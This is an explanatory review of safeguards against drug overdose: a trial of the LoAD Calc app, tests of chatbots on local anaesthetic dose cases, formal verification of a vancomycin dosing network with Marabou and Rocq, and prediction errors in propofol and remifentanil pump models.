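Stefani, Fubini and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mobile App (LoAD Calc)*, tested whether the app prevents calculation errors. They randomly assigned 50 anaesthetists at the Geneva hospitals to use either the app or their usual method, and asked each to work out the maximum dose for ten written cases. None had used the app before. The table shows the share of answers that exceeded the limit under three sets of rules.

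| Rules used to define an overdose | Usual method | LoAD Calc |
|---|---|---|
| The app's full rules | 79.2% | 12.0% |
| Ideal weight only | 60.4% | 4.0% |
| Actual weight only | 38.0% | 3.2% |

The 79.2% figure exaggerates how dangerous the usual methods are, because the researchers scored anaesthetists against the app's unusually strict rules. The comparison by actual weight is fairer, because many clinicians calculate doses that way, and it still shows the app reducing overdoses by more than 90%. The groups took about the same time, just under two minutes per case. About 10% of answers in each group were well below the maximum. The researchers counted these as underdoses, although a dose below the maximum may be right for the patient.

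The app's arithmetic is a hard limit, so the remaining 12% error rate had to come from people entering the wrong details or recording the wrong result. Stefani and colleagues think some participants confused milligrams with millilitres. The app displays millilitres, but half the cases required milligrams. When the researchers excluded ten participants with extreme answers, the app group's rate fell to 7.9%, against 78.6% in the other group. A cap that passes its result straight to a pump would avoid copying errors, but not errors in the patient's details.

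The app's developers ran the trial at one hospital, using written cases rather than patients. The trial is good evidence that the app reduces calculation errors, but it provides no direct evidence that the app reduces toxicity.

### Three chatbots on the same cases

In June 2024, the Geneva group gave the same ten cases to three general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT-4.0, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini 1.0, testing each once. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, Fubini and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers with LoAD Calc's rules. ChatGPT's doses exceeded the limit in 9 of 10 cases, and Copilot's in 6 of the 9 it answered. Gemini gave a dose range in only three cases and otherwise recommended consulting a specialist. In two of those three, even the lowest dose in the range was too high.

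In the unsafe cases, ChatGPT's doses were on average 198% above the limit, or about three times the permitted dose. The table shows four of these cases with the limits from the 2026 trial, which allow up to 1 mL more.

| Case | Limit, full rules | Limit, actual weight only | ChatGPT-4.0 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levobupivacaine, 120 kg, interacting drug | 115 mg | 240 mg | 240 mg | 240 mg |
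| Ropivacaine, 90 kg and 160 cm, over 70 | 127.5 mg | 270 mg | 270 mg | 33.75 mg |
| Lidocaine in a mixture, 60 kg, pregnant | 50 mg | 80 mg | 270 mg | 270 mg |
| Ropivacaine in a mixture, liver cirrhosis | 19 mL | 40 mL | 64 mL | no answer |

ChatGPT's overdoses seem to come more from missing rules than from bad arithmetic. In the first two cases, its answer is exactly the standard limit per kilogram times the patient's actual weight. If the limits are based on actual weight alone, its overdose rate falls from 90% to 40%. The four remaining overdoses are the four mixtures, where its answers seem to ignore the other drug.

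The anaesthetists who used their usual methods in the trial exceeded the full limits in 79% of answers and the limits based on actual weight in 38%, close to ChatGPT's 90% and 40%. Ten single answers are too few for a precise comparison, and these rates do not reflect the size of each overdose. Still, the results support running any proposed dose through a calculator, whether it comes from a person or a machine. LoAD Calc's limits would have reduced all the chatbots' overdoses to a permitted dose, but would not have corrected Copilot's 33.75 mg of ropivacaine, which was about a quarter of the maximum and might have left the patient in pain.

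The companies have since replaced all three models, so these scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. Repeats of the test with newer versions are hard to find. The journal lists four papers that cite *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*: two on calculators for dentists, the LoAD Calc trial, and a 2026 comparison of a language model with anaesthetists on maintenance doses during arm surgery.

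*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (Isleyen and Aydemir, 2026) put 36 questions on drugs in oral surgery to ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Two surgeons rated the answers on five-point scales rather than checking each dose against a numerical limit. *Can AI chatbots support regional anesthesia decisions*, an article from the regional anaesthesia education group NYSORA, describes a test of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Copilot and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. For a patient with chronic lung disease who needed a shoulder replacement, all four recommended a nerve block that can paralyse half of the diaphragm. A maximum-dose calculator would not catch that mistake, because the danger depends on where the anaesthetist injects the drug as well as how much.

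## Proving that a network cannot exceed the limit

A cap corrects an excessive dose after the network outputs it. A developer can instead try to prove, before anyone uses the network, that it never outputs one. Testing cannot prove this, because even a network with five inputs accepts far more combinations of values than anyone could run, and the tests may miss one that causes an overdose.

Sirman and colleagues built their vancomycin network to demonstrate such a proof. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) describe the software used for the proof in a companion paper, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, and verify a network of the same size.

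### Splitting the proof between two programs

An overdose depends on the network, which chooses the dose, and on the body, which absorbs and removes the drug. No single program handles both well. Solvers for neural networks can check every input in a range, but most need linear formulas, and they cannot track a drug over time. Proof assistants, which check each step of a proof written by a person, can handle exponentials and any number of doses, but they work poorly with trained networks, and even this small one has about 9,100 weights.

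The two papers therefore divide the work. Marabou, a solver, checks that the network has a certain property, ψ, for every permitted input. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks a proof that any dosing rule with this property keeps the concentration at or below the ceiling, however many doses the patient receives. With N for the network and Φ for the safety of the whole treatment, the two parts are

ψ(N), and for every dosing rule f, ψ(f) implies Φ(f).

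Together, the Marabou check and the Rocq proof establish Φ(N). A specification language called Vehicle translates a single statement of ψ into the forms that Marabou and Rocq need. Because the Rocq proof does not involve the network's weights, a developer who retrains the network has to repeat only the Marabou check.

Other tools analyse the network and the body together by calculating the range of concentrations the patient could reach at each step. These ranges are approximate and their errors accumulate, and Daggitt and colleagues note that such guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps. The Rocq proof has no such limit, although a two-week course at 12-hour intervals has only 28 doses.

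### The property

The property is that the concentration now, plus the highest concentration the new dose would produce on its own, is at most the ceiling.

The underlying model has one compartment and a drug taken by mouth. The body absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ, and a single dose D produces the concentration

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)).

This rises to a peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. If f(c) is the dose that the network recommends at concentration c, the property is

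c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe.

Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 L and the ceiling is 20 mg/L. The peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and each milligram of drug adds 0.0155 mg/L to it. The property becomes

c + 0.0155·D ≤ 20.

At a present concentration of 8 mg/L, the new dose may add 12 mg/L, so the largest permitted dose is about 775 mg.

The constant 0.0155 replaces the exponentials, which leaves a linear formula that Marabou can handle. The formula is also slightly conservative, because it counts the present 8 mg/L in full although the body removes some of it before the new dose peaks. The actual concentration after 775 mg reaches only 18.3 mg/L.

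### Checking every permitted input

Marabou searches for a counterexample, a permitted input for which the network's dose violates the property. The permitted inputs are concentrations from zero to the ceiling, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per µL, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg.

Each of the network's hidden units outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once the solver has fixed which units are at zero, the network becomes a linear formula, and a standard method can determine whether it allows a violation. The 192 hidden units have up to 2¹⁹² combinations, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once. The review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* explains that solvers of this kind either find a violation or prove that none exists. If the solver finds a violation,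 a developer can add it to the training data, retrain the network and run the solver again.

The exponentials in the formula for the peak are usually irrational numbers, which Vehicle cannot express, so the developer enters fractions just above and below them. The formula combines the fractions so that it always overestimates the peak. With the values that Daggitt and colleagues used, this overestimate lowers the largest permitted dose by about 0.1%.

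The other difficulty is that violating "at most 20 mg/L" means exceeding 20, a strict inequality that Marabou cannot handle. Sirman and colleagues therefore check the stricter condition "less than 20", but a patient at exactly 20 mg/L would fail it even with a dose of zero. Within 1% of the ceiling, they instead require the network to output a dose below a tiny threshold and count that dose as zero.

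Training a network only to imitate past doses does not ensure that it satisfies a condition at every point. Daggitt and colleagues added the condition to the training loss as a penalty, which made it a soft limit. The solver Marabou then confirmed that the trained network met the condition for all permitted inputs, which made it a hard limit.

### Why the limit holds for any number of doses

The Rocq proof adds up the concentrations from all the doses given so far. With τ for the interval between doses, the total is

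C_total(t) = Σ max(0, C(Dᵢ, t − i·τ)).

The maximum removes doses that the patient has not yet received, for which the formula would give a negative concentration.

The proof is by induction. It establishes the limit for one dose, then shows that if the limit holds for some number of doses, it also holds for one more. For a single dose, the property guarantees that c plus the dose's peak is at most the ceiling, so the concentration from the dose alone is also at most the ceiling.

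Suppose the total has stayed at or below the ceiling until the next dose is due, when it equals c′. From then on, the concentration has two parts. The part from earlier doses can only fall, because each of them has already peaked, so it never exceeds c′. The part from the new dose never exceeds that dose's peak. Their sum is therefore at most c′ plus the peak, which the property keeps at or below the ceiling. The same argument applies to every later dose.

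The step fails if the concentration from earlier doses is still rising. In the example, a patient with no drug in the blood may receive up to 1,292 mg. An hour after that dose, the concentration is 15.4 mg/L, and the patient may receive another 296 mg under the property. But the concentration from the first dose has not peaked, and the total reaches 24.4 mg/L even though both doses satisfied the property. The theorem therefore requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak. That time is 2.6 hours here, and the planned interval is 12 hours.

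Temperature and white cell count change during treatment, but Marabou has checked the property for every permitted value of both, so it holds at each dose.

In this model, the concentrations from separate doses add up exactly, because elimination is proportional to concentration. Both papers describe the total as an overestimate because the body removes the drug faster when more of it is present, but proportional elimination already includes that effect. The total is an overestimate only because it counts the current concentration in full. For a drug whose elimination slows at high concentrations, the total would be too low.

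### Drug already in the blood

The total includes only doses that the controller has given. If a patient starts with 8 mg/L from earlier treatment, that concentration determines the first dose but is then left out of the calculation. Sirman and colleagues leave it out in the single-dose case, where they start from a limit on c plus the new dose's concentration and keep only the limit on the new dose. Daggitt and colleagues begin their written proof with the case of no doses, which they call trivial because the concentration is then always 0. This is true only for a patient with no drug in the blood.

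In the example, the patient with 8 mg/L receives 775 mg. Twelve hours later, 5.2 mg/L remains from that dose and 2.4 mg/L from the earlier treatment. The theorem includes only the 5.2 mg/L, so it allows a second dose of up to 957 mg, which would raise the true concentration to 20.8 mg/L. For a patient who started at the ceiling, the second dose could raise the concentration to 24.7 mg/L.

This is a gap in the theorem, but the network may still behave safely. On a ward, a blood sample would show the full 7.6 mg/L, and the property would then limit the second dose to 801 mg. Adding a term for the initial drug, c·exp(−kₑt), to the total should close the gap. That term only decreases over time, so the induction would work as before, provided the body had finished absorbing the earlier treatment.

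### When the patient differs from the model

The guarantee depends on the rates and volume the developer enters. The table shows the effect of the 775 mg dose when one assumption is wrong. In every row, the current concentration is 8 mg/L and the ceiling is 20 mg/L.

| True situation | Present concentration plus the new dose's peak | Highest concentration reached |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 20.0 mg/L | 18.3 mg/L |
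| Volume of 35 L instead of 50 L | 25.1 mg/L | 23.4 mg/L |
| Elimination half as fast | 21.2 mg/L | 20.1 mg/L |
| Drug given by vein over one hour | 22.7 mg/L | 22.0 mg/L |

The built-in margin covers small errors. If the other assumptions are correct, it keeps the dose below the ceiling as long as the true volume is at least about 44 L, so it does not cover a volume of 35 L.

The last row matters most for vancomycin. According to DrugBank, a drug database, doctors give vancomycin intravenously for infections of the blood, heart valves, bones and lungs, and by mouth for infections of the gut. A model of absorption from the gut therefore does not fit the patients for whom a limit on blood concentration matters, because an infusion raises the concentration faster and higher than absorption from the gut does.

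The same induction would be simpler for a rapid injection, because the concentration falls as soon as the injection ends. The property becomes c + D/V ≤ C_safe, the formula for capping a single injection, which does not depend on the absorption or elimination rate. The maximum dose in the example is then 600 mg instead of 775 mg.

Sirman and colleagues also simplified their model to a single compartment to keep the proof manageable. The *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin* model in nlmixr2's open-source library has two compartments and is based on data from 28 adults who received the drug intravenously for heart surgery. A proof that used the total volume of both compartments, instead of the smaller volume that the drug enters first, would underestimate the early peak in concentration.

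The guarantee also covers only inputs within the permitted ranges. A white cell count of 6,000 per µL is normal in a healthy adult but below the range that Marabou checked, so a patient who recovers can leave the verified range. In the simulation that produced the training data, Sirman and colleagues kept temperature and white cell count within fixed limits. A dosing program would have to check its inputs and withhold its recommendation when any input is out of range.

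### Covering many patients with one check

Sirman and colleagues describe the proof as general across patients. The Rocq half is, because it works for any valid rates and volume, but each Marabou check uses one set of values. In the model that generated the training data, volume varies with weight and age. The property cannot include this variation, because the formula would then divide the network's dose by a quantity that depends on another input and would no longer be linear.

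One check can still cover a range of patients if it uses the smallest volume among them, where each milligram raises the peak most. A network that passes for that volume also passes for larger ones at the same rates, but it must give patients with larger volumes less than they could safely receive. Suppose volume is 0.7 L per kilogram, which gives 35 L at 50 kg and 70 L at 100 kg. At a present concentration of 8 mg/L, a check at 35 L limits every patient to 542 mg, although the heaviest could safely receive 1,085 mg. Separate checks for narrower weight bands would reduce this difference.

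The values in the file that Daggitt and colleagues exported to Rocq seem to be placeholders. The absorption rate is 4.5, the elimination rate 3.5, the volume 10, the ceiling 30 and the dosing interval 2, all without units. If the rates are per hour, the drug's half-life is 12 minutes, compared with several hours for vancomycin. Less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due, compared with 43% in the example above, so accumulation hardly matters. However, the small volume makes the check strict. If the units are litres and milligrams, a network that passes the check also satisfies the property for the example patient at a ceiling of 30 mg/L.

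Neither program checks units. Sirman and colleagues state concentrations in mmol/L, but they presumably meant mg/L. Vancomycin weighs about 1,449 g per mole, so 30 mmol/L would be about 43,000 mg/L, far above any clinical ceiling. The proof is valid in either unit, so a hospital that entered the wrong one would still get a valid proof, but for a limit that would not protect patients.

*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) handles uncertainty about patients' responses differently. It uses ten models of how propofol lowers blood pressure, each fitted to one at-risk patient. For each model, it calculates the viability kernel, the set of states from which some permitted infusion can keep the patient within the safety limits. The controller must stay in the states that all ten kernels share.

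This protects the most sensitive of the ten patients but may leave others with too little anaesthetic. The system therefore compares measured blood pressure with each model's prediction and discards any model that is wrong by more than 17 percentage points. In the clinical data, the first few minutes were enough to exclude outlying models. The guarantee holds only if the real patient matches one of the ten, which the developers concede may be unrealistic, and it assumes the pharmacokinetics are known. A vancomycin system could use the same approach, starting with the smallest plausible volume and repeating the check with a larger one once blood samples rule out the smallest.

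### What Rocq accepts without proof

Rocq checks every step of the induction, about 1,200 lines in all, but it does not check Marabou's result. The file that Vehicle exports lists the network's properties as axioms, statements that Rocq accepts without proof. An error in Marabou or in the translation could therefore invalidate the final theorem, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mistranslation unlikely because Vehicle's language is small and simple.

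The result also applies only to one network file and one set of values. Vehicle stores the values with the result, and a fingerprint of the network file that reveals later changes. These records are useful because mistakes are easy to make. A sample command in the companion paper sets absorption to 3.5 and elimination to 4.5, while the exported file has them the other way round. This is probably a slip in the text, but a check with the sample command's values would permit doses 29% higher.

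Both groups hope to replace the axioms with certificates, which record the solver's reasoning so that a proof assistant can check it. In 2025 Desmartin, Isac and colleagues published a verified checker for Marabou's proofs, written in another theorem prover, Imandra, but Vehicle does not yet pass such certificates to Rocq.

### Safe doses and useful doses

The property has no lower limit, so a network that always recommended almost no drug would pass the check. The proof is therefore no evidence that Sirman and colleagues' network would treat an infection, and they did not evaluate its dosing.

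A ceiling can also be too low for the drug to work. In the example, a controller that always gave the largest permitted dose would settle at about 798 mg every 12 hours. With a clearance of 5 L/h, the daily AUC would be 319 mg·h/L, below the recommended 400–600. Raising the ceiling to 30 mg/L would bring the AUC to 479, but guaranteeing a limit on total exposure would require proving a separate property, just as it requires a separate cap.

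For a concentration ceiling this simple, capping the network's output is a strong alternative to using the solver. The Rocq theorem applies to any dosing rule with the property, and a network followed by the cap D ≤ (20 − c)/0.0155 has it automatically. The developer then needs neither Marabou nor the axioms about the network, and the cap can use each patient's own volume. The solver's check is still useful as a second layer, because it shows that the network would respect the limit even if the cap failed. It also finds bad recommendations before the network is used on patients, while a cap only corrects them one at a time.

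Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that deriving and proving such properties takes a lot of time, and that some systems have no suitable linear property. Solvers for nonlinear formulas exist, but Daggitt and colleagues say they do not yet support the standard input format that Vehicle needs. Sirman and colleagues next want to verify a controller trained by reinforcement learning on past records, and to extend the method to drugs that raise blood pressure.

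They also hope to generalise the Rocq proof to any system of equations whose solution is continuous, almost everywhere smooth and has a global peak. The induction also requires that the concentration from each dose not rise again after its peak. Some drugs pass from the liver into the gut, which absorbs them again, and this can cause a second, smaller peak hours later. For such a drug, the next dose would have to come after the last rise was over, or the property would have to include a margin for the later peak.

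## Why concentrations exceed the ceiling despite a model

A cap, a selection rule or a proof can work as designed and still let a patient's drug concentration exceed the ceiling, because each limits only the predicted concentration. How often this happens depends mainly on the size of the prediction errors. Anaesthesia researchers have long measured these errors by taking blood samples while a pump delivers the drug, and the same measures work for learned models.

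### How researchers measure the error

For a single blood sample, the prediction error is

PE = (measured − predicted)/predicted × 100%.

If a pump displays 4 mg/L and the laboratory measures 5 mg/L, the error is +25%. Positive errors are the dangerous ones because the patient has more drug in the blood than the pump shows, and so can exceed the ceiling while the display stays below it. Researchers usually take the median error for each patient and then the median across patients. This median prediction error (MDPE) measures bias. The median absolute prediction error (MDAPE) ignores the sign and measures the typical size of the error. Five patients with errors of −40%, −20%, 0%, 20% and 40% have an MDPE of 0% and an MDAPE of 20%.

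In *What's New in Intravenous Anaesthesia?*, Vellinga, Valk and colleagues (2022) report that researchers have suggested an MDPE below 20% and an MDAPE below 40% as limits for acceptable performance. Neither limit refers to a safety ceiling. At an MDAPE of 40%, half of the patients have a typical error above 40%.

### From prediction error to exceedance

Suppose measured concentrations scatter log-normally around the predicted ones, with no bias. The standard deviation on the log scale, σ, is then roughly the MDAPE divided by 0.67, because half of a normal distribution lies within 0.67 standard deviations of its centre. An MDAPE of 25% gives a σ of about 0.37. If the ceiling is L and the dose aims at a concentration T, the exceedance probability is

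P = 1 − Φ( ln(L/T)/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a ceiling of 5 mg/L and a target of 3.5 mg/L, about 17% of patients exceed the ceiling. To hold this to 5%, the target can be no higher than L·exp(−1.645·σ), or about 2.7 mg/L.

| MDAPE | σ | Patients above 5 mg/L with a target of 3.5 mg/L | Highest target that keeps 95% below 5 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 1% | 3.9 mg/L |
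| 20% | 0.30 | 11% | 3.1 mg/L |
| 25% | 0.37 | 17% | 2.7 mg/L |
| 30% | 0.44 | 21% | 2.4 mg/L |
| 40% | 0.59 | 27% | 1.9 mg/L |

A lower target leaves more patients with too little drug. If the drug needs 2 mg/L to work and the MDAPE is 25%, lowering the target from 3.5 to 2.7 mg/L raises the share of patients below 2 mg/L from 7% to 20%. If a program instead gave each patient the highest dose with a predicted concentration at or below the ceiling, half of the patients would exceed the ceiling.

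Bias adds to the risk. With the same σ of 0.37 and measured concentrations typically 20% above the predictions, 32% of patients exceed the ceiling at a target of 3.5 mg/L, and the target has to fall to about 2.3 mg/L to bring this down to 5%. A model exactly at both suggested limits, with a bias of +20% and an MDAPE of 40%, puts 38% of patients over the ceiling at a target of 3.5 mg/L. A developer therefore can't treat "clinically acceptable" accuracy as evidence that a ceiling will hold. (The calculation also takes the ceiling as known, although the thresholds behind it are uncertain.)

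These percentages describe a single moment. If each patient's error stayed constant through an operation, the same 17% of patients would be over the ceiling the whole time. If the errors at ten different moments were independent, 84% of patients would exceed it at least once, most of them briefly. Real errors fall between these two cases, so studies often also report "wobble", which measures how much the error varies within a patient.

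The log-normal assumption is least reliable for large errors, which matter most for a ceiling. The best network that Maurel and colleagues tested for a change of tacrolimus dose had a median error of 13.2%. If its errors were log-normal, about 70% of patients would be within 20% of the true exposure, close to the 67.5% in the simulation. But fewer than one of the 1,100 test patients would have an error above 100%, and the network averaged between five and six. Errors that large are overpredictions, which lead to underdosing, but they show that large errors can be more common than the median suggests. Counting exceedances in held-out patients is therefore safer than calculating them from a median error.

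### Propofol pumps

Many newer pumps use the Eleveld model to dose propofol. Its developers pooled thirty studies with more than 15,000 measured concentrations, from newborns to elderly patients. Its main test is *Prospective clinical validation of the Eleveld propofol pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model in general anaesthesia* (Vellinga, Hannivoort and colleagues, 2021), which enrolled 25 children, 25 adults, 25 older patients and 25 obese adults. *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model* (Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median absolute performance error (MDAPE) was below 30% in every group, and that the bias was within 20% in all but the older patients, where it was −27%.

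A negative bias means the older patients had less propofol in their blood than the pump displayed, which made an overdose less likely and too light an anaesthetic more likely. In the other groups, even with no bias, an MDAPE near 30% would put about a fifth of patients over a ceiling of 5 mg/L at a target of 3.5 mg/L.

Newer validations add little about concentration, so the 2021 study remains the best evidence on the size of the Eleveld model's prediction errors. Chatzistavridis and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and describe one prospective study from that year, by Driesens and colleagues, in adult, older and obese patients under sedation. Patients' vital signs stayed stable during the procedures, but the study did not assess errors in predicted concentration.

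In *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol*, a systematic review of 17 studies, Šafránková and Bruthans (2025) conclude that none of the three most widely used models is best for every group of patients. The older Schnider model has less bias in elderly people. In one study of 38 patients, the still older Marsh model underestimated propofol concentrations, which is dangerous because the true concentration can exceed the ceiling while the predicted one stays below it.

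Clinicians usually limit propofol by its effect, so errors in the predicted effect matter too. The Eleveld model also predicts the bispectral index (BIS). In a 2024 study of 40 patients that Chatzistavridis and colleagues describe, the median error was only −1.9 units overall, but for individual patients it ranged from −18.5 to 24.3. With errors that large, a controller that relied on the predicted BIS could leave some patients outside the recommended range of 40 to 60.

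### Remifentanil in children having heart surgery

Remifentanil is a very short-acting opioid that anaesthetists often infuse alongside propofol. Remifentanil models can perform well in patients like those used to build them. The review *Advances in pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic modeling for anesthesia, 1987–2024* lists a 2003 evaluation of remifentanil pumps that found a bias between −15% and +1% and an MDAPE of 19% to 30%, depending on the target.

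*Population pharmacokinetics of remifentanil in infants and children undergoing cardiac surgery* (Sam, Hammer and Drover, 2009) reports on nine children aged six months to four years who received the drug from a pump programmed with the Minto model, which describes adults. The MDPE and the MDAPE were both 256%, so measured concentrations were typically about 3.6 times the predicted ones. Because the two figures are equal, nearly all of the error was in the same direction. The anaesthetists set targets of 1 to 8 ng/mL, but the average measured concentration was between 11.7 and 13.8 ng/mL in each phase of surgery. With an error of this size, a limit of 8 ng/mL on the displayed concentration would have allowed a true concentration of about 28 ng/mL.

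The danger was relying on the displayed number. The anaesthetists adjusted the infusion by blood pressure, so the children may have needed these concentrations, and the study does not report any harm from them.

The Minto equation for clearance is a straight-line fit to adults aged 20 to 85, and it can be far off when extrapolated to a toddler. *Machine Learning Prediction and Validation of Plasma Concentration–Time Profiles* (Iwata, Kageyama and Handa, 2025) reproduces the equation, which gives 2.6 L/min for a 40-year-old with 55 kg of lean body mass. It subtracts only 0.0191 L/min for each kilogram less and adds 0.0162 L/min for each year younger, so the result for a two-year-old with 10 kg of lean mass is 2.4 L/min, almost the adult value. Sam and colleagues estimated 0.24 L/min in their patients. A tenfold overestimate would produce an even larger error than 256%, so the pump probably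 did not use the equation in exactly this form.

Sam and colleagues then fitted a new model to the same nine children, with an MDPE of 2.4% and an MDAPE of 21.6%. The review of anaesthetic models lists these figures for a 2009 study but omits the 256%. The two figures describe how well the new model fits the children used to build it, and even among those children the typical error for an individual child ranged from 8% to 61%.

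In the new model, a patient's volume of distribution also changes during an operation, increasing to 2.4 times its earlier value when the heart-lung machine takes over. In simulations of a regimen designed to hold 14 ng/mL, 60% of patients had concentrations between 8.3 and 23.1 ng/mL, and the other 40% were outside that wide range.

### Errors in formulas, software and settings

Some errors come from how a pump applies a model. The Schnider model calculates propofol clearance partly from lean body mass, and less lean mass means faster clearance. For men, lean body mass is usually estimated as 1.1·W − 128·(W/H)², with weight W in kilograms and height H in centimetres. For a man 170 cm tall, the estimate peaks at 68 kg when he weighs 124 kg, then falls to 43 kg when he weighs 200 kg. Šafránková and Bruthans explain that the calculated clearance therefore rises to unrealistic levels in very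 obese patients, which would make the pump infuse too much. Manufacturers changed the algorithm to prevent this. Vellinga and colleagues put the model's upper limit at a body mass index of 37 in women and 42 in men, close to where the estimate starts to fall.

Milliet (2025), in *Identification of an error in the implementation of the Eleveld model*, reports a similar problem that led to underdosing. A B. Braun pump proposed a first dose of 162 mg of propofol for a man weighing 100 kg, which Milliet thought looked low. Comparison with an independent simulator, which gave 192 mg, revealed the error. The pump's software was replacing the actual weight of obese patients with a lower, adjusted weight, although the Eleveld model needs the actual weight. The manufacturer acknowledged the error and planned an update. A similar error could just as easily cause overdosing, and a check against a ceiling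 would not detect it if the check used the same faulty calculation.

A wrong setting can have the same effect. The Eleveld model has a switch for other anaesthetic drugs, which pumps often label as opioid use. According to Chatzistavridis and colleagues, turning it on reduces the assumed propofol clearance by about 10% at age 35 and 18% at age 70. If the model's adjustment is correct and an anaesthetist leaves the switch off for a 70-year-old receiving an opioid, the pump uses a clearance 22% too high. During a long infusion, the true concentration then settles 22% above the displayed one. The 2021 validation used the opioid setting in every patient, so it did not test the model with the switch off.

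Some anaesthetists mix remifentanil into the propofol syringe. Absalom and Schnider advise against this, partly because changing the propofol target can cause large swings in remifentanil concentration. A pump running only a propofol model cannot enforce a ceiling on remifentanil.

### Learning from doses that clinicians chose

Learned models can have all of these problems and some of their own. For example, they can learn the effect of the dose poorly, which made the tacrolimus network described earlier inaccurate after a dose change. Maurel and colleagues also tested what happens when the doses in the training data depend on the patient, as they do in hospital records.

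A simulation study compared two ways of assigning patients either 400 or 800 mg of a drug. One assigned the doses at random. The other gave 800 mg mostly to patients who eliminated the drug quickly, so that both dose groups had similar exposure. An existing type of neural network, trained on each dataset, fit the training regimen about equally well in both cases, but its error on new regimens rose from 14.4% with random doses to 32.4% with adjusted ones.

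The network trained on adjusted doses learned an effect of dose only 0.46 times as large as the true one. If exposure is proportional to dose, a clinician who raised the dose from 350 to 850 mg would increase exposure by 143%, but the network would forecast a rise of about 12%. Checks on the original dose would not reveal this error.

Maurel and colleagues' design reduced the problem by using separate variables for the drug and the patient. Each dose adds to the drug variables and leaves the patient variables unchanged. Trained on the same adjusted doses, this network had an error of 12.3% and learned 0.81 of the true effect. When the researchers also fed the dose into the part of the network that describes the patient, the network lost the effect of dose in the same way as the older one.

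In anaesthesia, clinicians' adjustments can reverse the apparent effect of a drug. Absalom and Schnider describe an analysis of more than 4,500 patients in which higher propofol concentrations were associated with a weaker effect, probably because anaesthetists gave more to patients who responded less or whose surgery was more stimulating. A network trained on these records to predict the BIS could predict lighter anaesthesia at higher propofol concentrations, and a controller that relied on it would respond to light anaesthesia by reducing the dose. Statistical adjustment could in principle correct this, but only if the records included everything that influenced the anaesthetists, and records rarely include how stimulating the surgery was.

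### Doses above those in the data

The risk grows when a program recommends a dose higher than any in its training data. In another simulation by Maurel and colleagues, with training doses of 400 and 800 mg, the error for a first dose of 1,200 mg was 91.0% with the older network and 7.5% with the new design. But elimination in this simulation was proportional to concentration, which makes concentrations at high doses easy to predict from those at low doses. When elimination was saturable and each patient had received only one regimen, neither network learned the saturation, and both attributed its effect to the patients who had received the high dose.

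Traditional models have the same weakness if their equations assume that elimination is proportional to concentration. Vellinga and colleagues give the example of the sedative dexmedetomidine, for which a widely used model is safe for targets up to 2 ng/mL. At higher concentrations the body eliminates the drug less efficiently than the model assumes, so the true concentration may be higher than the pump predicts.

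Real patients provide only an indirect test, because nobody can receive two different doses in exactly the same condition. Maurel and colleagues predicted drug exposure at the later visit in 91 pairs of consecutive visits by 32 kidney transplant patients.

| Method | Median error, all pairs | Median error, dose changed by at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on simulated patients only | 32.6% | 38.1% |
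| Same network, adapted to the other real patients | 21.1% | 22.4% |
| Bayesian estimation with a published model | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| Assuming that exposure stays the same | 23.4% | 23.4% |

The adapted network was the most accurate, but only slightly better than assuming no change. Bias is more relevant to a ceiling than accuracy. After a dose change, Bayesian estimation typically predicted an exposure 21% too low, so the true exposure was about 27% higher than the forecast. The adapted network's predictions were only 5% too low. Part of the error came from changes in the patients between visits, such as a rise in the share of red cells in their blood, which no model of the dose alone could have predicted.

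Maurel and colleagues also found that the network's estimates of its uncertainty were poorly calibrated in simulation, so a safety margin calculated from them would be wrong.

### Implausible concentration curves

A plain neural network can fit measured concentrations well and still predict curves that no patient could have. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in Pharmacometrics*, Janssen, Bennis and Mathôt (2022) trained one on real concentrations of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The inputs were age, sex, dose and the time since the dose. The network reproduced the general shape of the curve within the period covered by its training data. Beyond that period, it predicted that the concentration would rise again without another dose. When the researchers set the dose to zero, it still predicted a concentration.

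Such a network uses dose and time as ordinary numerical inputs, with no built-in requirement that the drug in the blood come from a dose or that its concentration eventually fall. Developers can add artificial examples with a dose of zero, but they cannot add the concentrations that real patients would have had at doses they never received.

A standard random forest predicts by averaging concentrations from its training data, so it can never predict a value above the highest one there. If the highest concentration was 4 mg/L, every dose, however large, would pass a check against a ceiling of 5 mg/L.

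Pharmacokinetic equations remove several of these faults. A network can predict a patient's clearance and volumes, which compartment equations convert into a concentration curve. The predicted concentration is then zero when the dose is zero, falls after the last dose, and accounts for drug left over from earlier doses. Janssen and colleagues showed that a network of this kind correctly predicted no warfarin when the dose was zero. Clinicians can also compare the predicted clearance and volumes with published values.

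However, the equations do not guarantee a realistic peak. Janssen, Bennis and colleagues (2024) tested such networks on factor VIII, the clotting protein that people with haemophilia A lack, in *On inductive biases for the robust and interpretable prediction of drug concentrations*. They simulated patients measured at about 4, 24 and 48 hours after a dose. The unconstrained network matched all three measurements, but for some patients it predicted a peak as high as 1,340 IU/dL. By comparison, a dose of 50 IU/kg mixed into a plasma volume of about 50 mL/kg would give roughly 100 IU/dL.

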